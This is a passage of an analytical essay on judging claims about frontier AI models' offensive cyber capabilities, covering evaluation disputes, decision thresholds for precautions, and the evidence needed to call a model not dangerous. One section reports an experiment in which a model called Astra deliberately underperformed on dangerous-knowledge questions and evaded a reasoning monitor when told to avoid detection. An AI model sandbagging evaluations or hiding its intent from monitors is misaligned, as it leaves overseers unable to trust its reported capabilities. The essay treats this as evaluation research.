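Both accounts can be true. Irregular reported what it observed and did not claim that Astra could do no more. OpenAI gave Astra 41 hours on the browser in total, along with web access and dozens of helpers. Irregular has published no comparable budget, and it usually has only two or three days for an entire evaluation. The two tests may also have used different browsers, or Irregular may reserve "fully hardened" for something stronger than a standard public release.

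Irregular could settle this by testing Astra on the browser version that OpenAI used, with every protection on and the same resources. If Astra failed repeatedly, OpenAI's success would look like luck or unreported help. If it succeeded, Irregular's earlier finding would reflect the budget or the choice of targets. Both organisations should also list the active protections, which they could do without naming the product.

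#### Which condition has better support?

OpenAI and Irregular each have evidence for only part of the zero-day condition. OpenAI's two targets were well protected but too few to count as "many". Irregular's solved challenges covered many products, but none that were fully hardened. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench doesn't provide the missing evidence. In that test, Astra broke four of five runtimes but only five of 14 file parsers and one of three programs that control outgoing traffic, and OpenAI protects all of these components with further layers.

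The word "critical" in the condition has had less attention than "many" and "hardened". OpenAI's scenarios for catastrophic harm include disrupting industrial control systems and breaking into international financial systems, but none of the published case studies involves either. A browser or kernel could count as critical because so many important organisations depend on it. OpenAI should say whether it interprets the word that way.

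The end-to-end condition requires "hardened targets" but omits the words "real-world", "critical" and "many", so a simulated network can satisfy it, and a single one may be enough. Zero Energy is good evidence for meeting the condition except at the start of the attack, where a configuration mistake gave the model something like an existing foothold.

Under the proposed standard, the evidence that Astra meets the zero-day condition deserves partial credit. The end-to-end evidence deserves somewhat more, because a government institute ran the test and repeated it. Meeting either condition is enough for the rating. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that Astra meets the zero-day condition and a 70% chance that it meets the end-to-end one. If the two judgements were independent, the chance that it meets at least one would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.3, or 88%. But both depend on how one reads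 "hardened", so the chance is between 70% and 88%. The rating is probably correct, though the evidence for it was weaker when OpenAI announced it in September.

### Who carries the burden of proof?

In June, Ottenheimer advised companies not to pay a premium for Mythos Preview or rely on it until there was independent verification. He argued mainly that the people vouching for the model stood to profit from it. Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public on 1 June and expanded access to about 150 organisations the next day. Google, Nvidia and Cisco, which were trying out the model, were also investors in Anthropic.

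These interests are a good reason to discount praise from partners, but they don't make the claim false. Ottenheimer also draws stronger conclusions than some of the evidence supports. He reduces Mozilla's 271 Firefox bugs to "roughly three" by comparing them with the advisory, but Mozilla groups many bugs under one CVE record.

Others argue that defenders need to act now. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as the Zero Energy results, says that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency wants organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. The NCSC had reviewed Zero Energy's design and was responding to the result, so its warning should not count as a second confirmation of what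 Astra can do.

Willison quotes the writer Drew Breunig's economic argument for speed. If a model keeps finding exploits for as long as someone pays for tokens, defenders have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. A defender who waits for proof gives attackers time to search the same code. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a related warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

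Waiting for a visible increase in attacks would have been a poor policy in 2026. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the head of the NCSC warned on 3 November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

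However, that rise does little to validate the developers' claims. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. Organisations had good reason to act early even if all the developers' claims about finding zero-days were false.

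### Believing a claim and acting on it

Much of this dispute goes away once belief and action are separate questions. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *C* the cost of a precaution and *L* the loss the precaution would avert if the claim is true. Without the precaution, the expected avoidable loss is *pL*. The precaution is worth taking when *pL* > *C*, or:

*p* > *C*/*L*

For example, a hospital is deciding whether to patch its internet-facing systems within hours, which would cost an extra £100,000 a year. A serious breach would cost it £20 million. The hospital estimates that if the claims about AI are true, its yearly risk of such a breach rises by 10 percentage points, and that faster patching would prevent half of the additional breaches. *L* is then £20 million × 0.10 × 0.5, or £1 million, and the threshold is £100,000 ÷ £1 million, or 10%. A manager who thinks the claims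 are only 30% likely to be true should still pay for the patching, because the expected saving of £300,000 a year exceeds the cost.

The same manager could reasonably refuse to buy the model. Ottenheimer gives Mythos Preview's price as about five times that of Anthropic's public Opus model. If the hospital's IT supplier spends £100,000 a year on Opus, switching would cost £400,000 more for the same usage. If the stronger model would avert an additional £600,000 in losses were the claims true, buying it is worthwhile only if the probability that they are true exceeds about 67%. At 30%, the supplier should wait for better evidence, so Ottenheimer's advice is sound for this purchase even though the NCSC's is sound for patching.

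Many precautions have some value even if the claim is false. If that value is *B*, the threshold falls to (*C* − *B*)/*L*. Faster patching also stops ordinary attackers, and the NCSC's November findings suggest that this benefit is large. If the benefit is worth £60,000 a year to the hospital, the threshold falls from 10% to 4%. If it is worth more than £100,000, the hospital should patch faster whether or not it believes the claims.

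Waiting for proof also loses money. At 30%, the original example gives an expected saving of about £5,800 a week for a cost of about £1,900, so the hospital loses nearly £4,000 on average for each week it waits. If the claims prove false, it can return to slower patching. The argument for acting before there is proof would be weaker if the precaution were hard to reverse, such as replacing an entire computer system.

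Estimating *L* is the difficult part. If faster patching would avert only £200,000 in losses, the threshold in the original example rises to 50%, and a manager whose estimate is 30% should not pay for it on these grounds. The rule can't remove that uncertainty, but people can use it to tell whether they disagree about the model or about their own exposure.

#### When the developer decides

OpenAI followed something like this rule in August, before it concluded that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. By the time it announced the rating on 1 September, OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release.

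A developer's own threshold may be too high, because it pays for the delay while other people suffer most of the damage from an attack. Suppose a delay costs the company $50 million and would avert $1 billion in damage if the model is dangerous. For society as a whole, the delay is worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 5%. If the company would bear only $100 million of the damage, its own threshold is 50%. A developer that weighs only its own costs would therefore release the model at probabilities between 5% and 50%, where a delay is justified. This is a strong argument for fixing the precautions in advance and giving someone outside the company a say in when they apply.

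### Why "not dangerous" needs stronger evidence

One genuine success shows that a model has an ability, while a failure may only reflect a weak test. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can break into a certain kind of network, and the test would reveal the ability in 60% of models that have it. If the model fails, the probability that it has the ability falls to (0.5 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or about 29%. A verified success would raise it to nearly 100%.

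The hospital in the example should keep its precautions, because 29% is above its 10% threshold. To bring the probability below 10%, the test would have to catch about 89% of capable models. The less a precaution costs relative to the loss it prevents, the better a test must be to justify dropping the precaution.

Repeating a weak test doesn't solve the problem, since a poor harness can fail the same way every time. Even with a good harness, a tester needs 299 failures in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

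#### Showing that the test could have caught the ability

Medical laboratories check a test on a sample known to be positive before they trust a negative result. The equivalent for a cyber evaluation is to check it on a model known to have the ability. Both Astra models have now served as this check for Zero Energy, so a failure there by another company's model will be much more informative. Nobody has done such a check for Irregular's seven Elite challenges.

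OpenAI's biology tests show how to deal with refusals. On one multiple-choice test, Astra scored 63%, well below the expert benchmark of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The adjusted score probably overstates what the model knows, but a claim of safety should hold even under that assumption. For its tests of the Critical level in biology, OpenAI also reports results from a version of the model that does not refuse.

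Deliberate underperformance is harder to exclude. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor read the model's reasoning for signs that it was failing on purpose. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions the model had deliberately failed, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not hide its intentions when OpenAI only mentioned the monitoring, and the experiment doesn't show that it would underperform without being told to. But OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried. For models like this one, reasoning that shows no sign of deliberate underperformance should therefore be treated as weak evidence of safety.

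#### The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol is not Critical

Readers can apply this standard to OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical. Sol never solved Zero Energy and broke only one of the 22 targets in Sandbox Bench. Both results are consistent with the rating.

The evidence on Sol still falls short of the minimum, because nobody has published evidence that its performance had levelled off. It supports only the narrower claim that Sol did not reach the Critical level under the conditions tested. A company could reasonably use lighter safeguards for Sol than for Astra on that basis, but it should not conclude that Sol cannot reach that level.

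A finding of "not dangerous" also needs an expiry date, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audit findings. Mythos Preview failed AISI's Cooling Tower range in April, but a newer version solved it a month later, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The finding should therefore apply only to the version tested, and testers should repeat their tests whenever the model, its tools or the affordable budget changes substantially.
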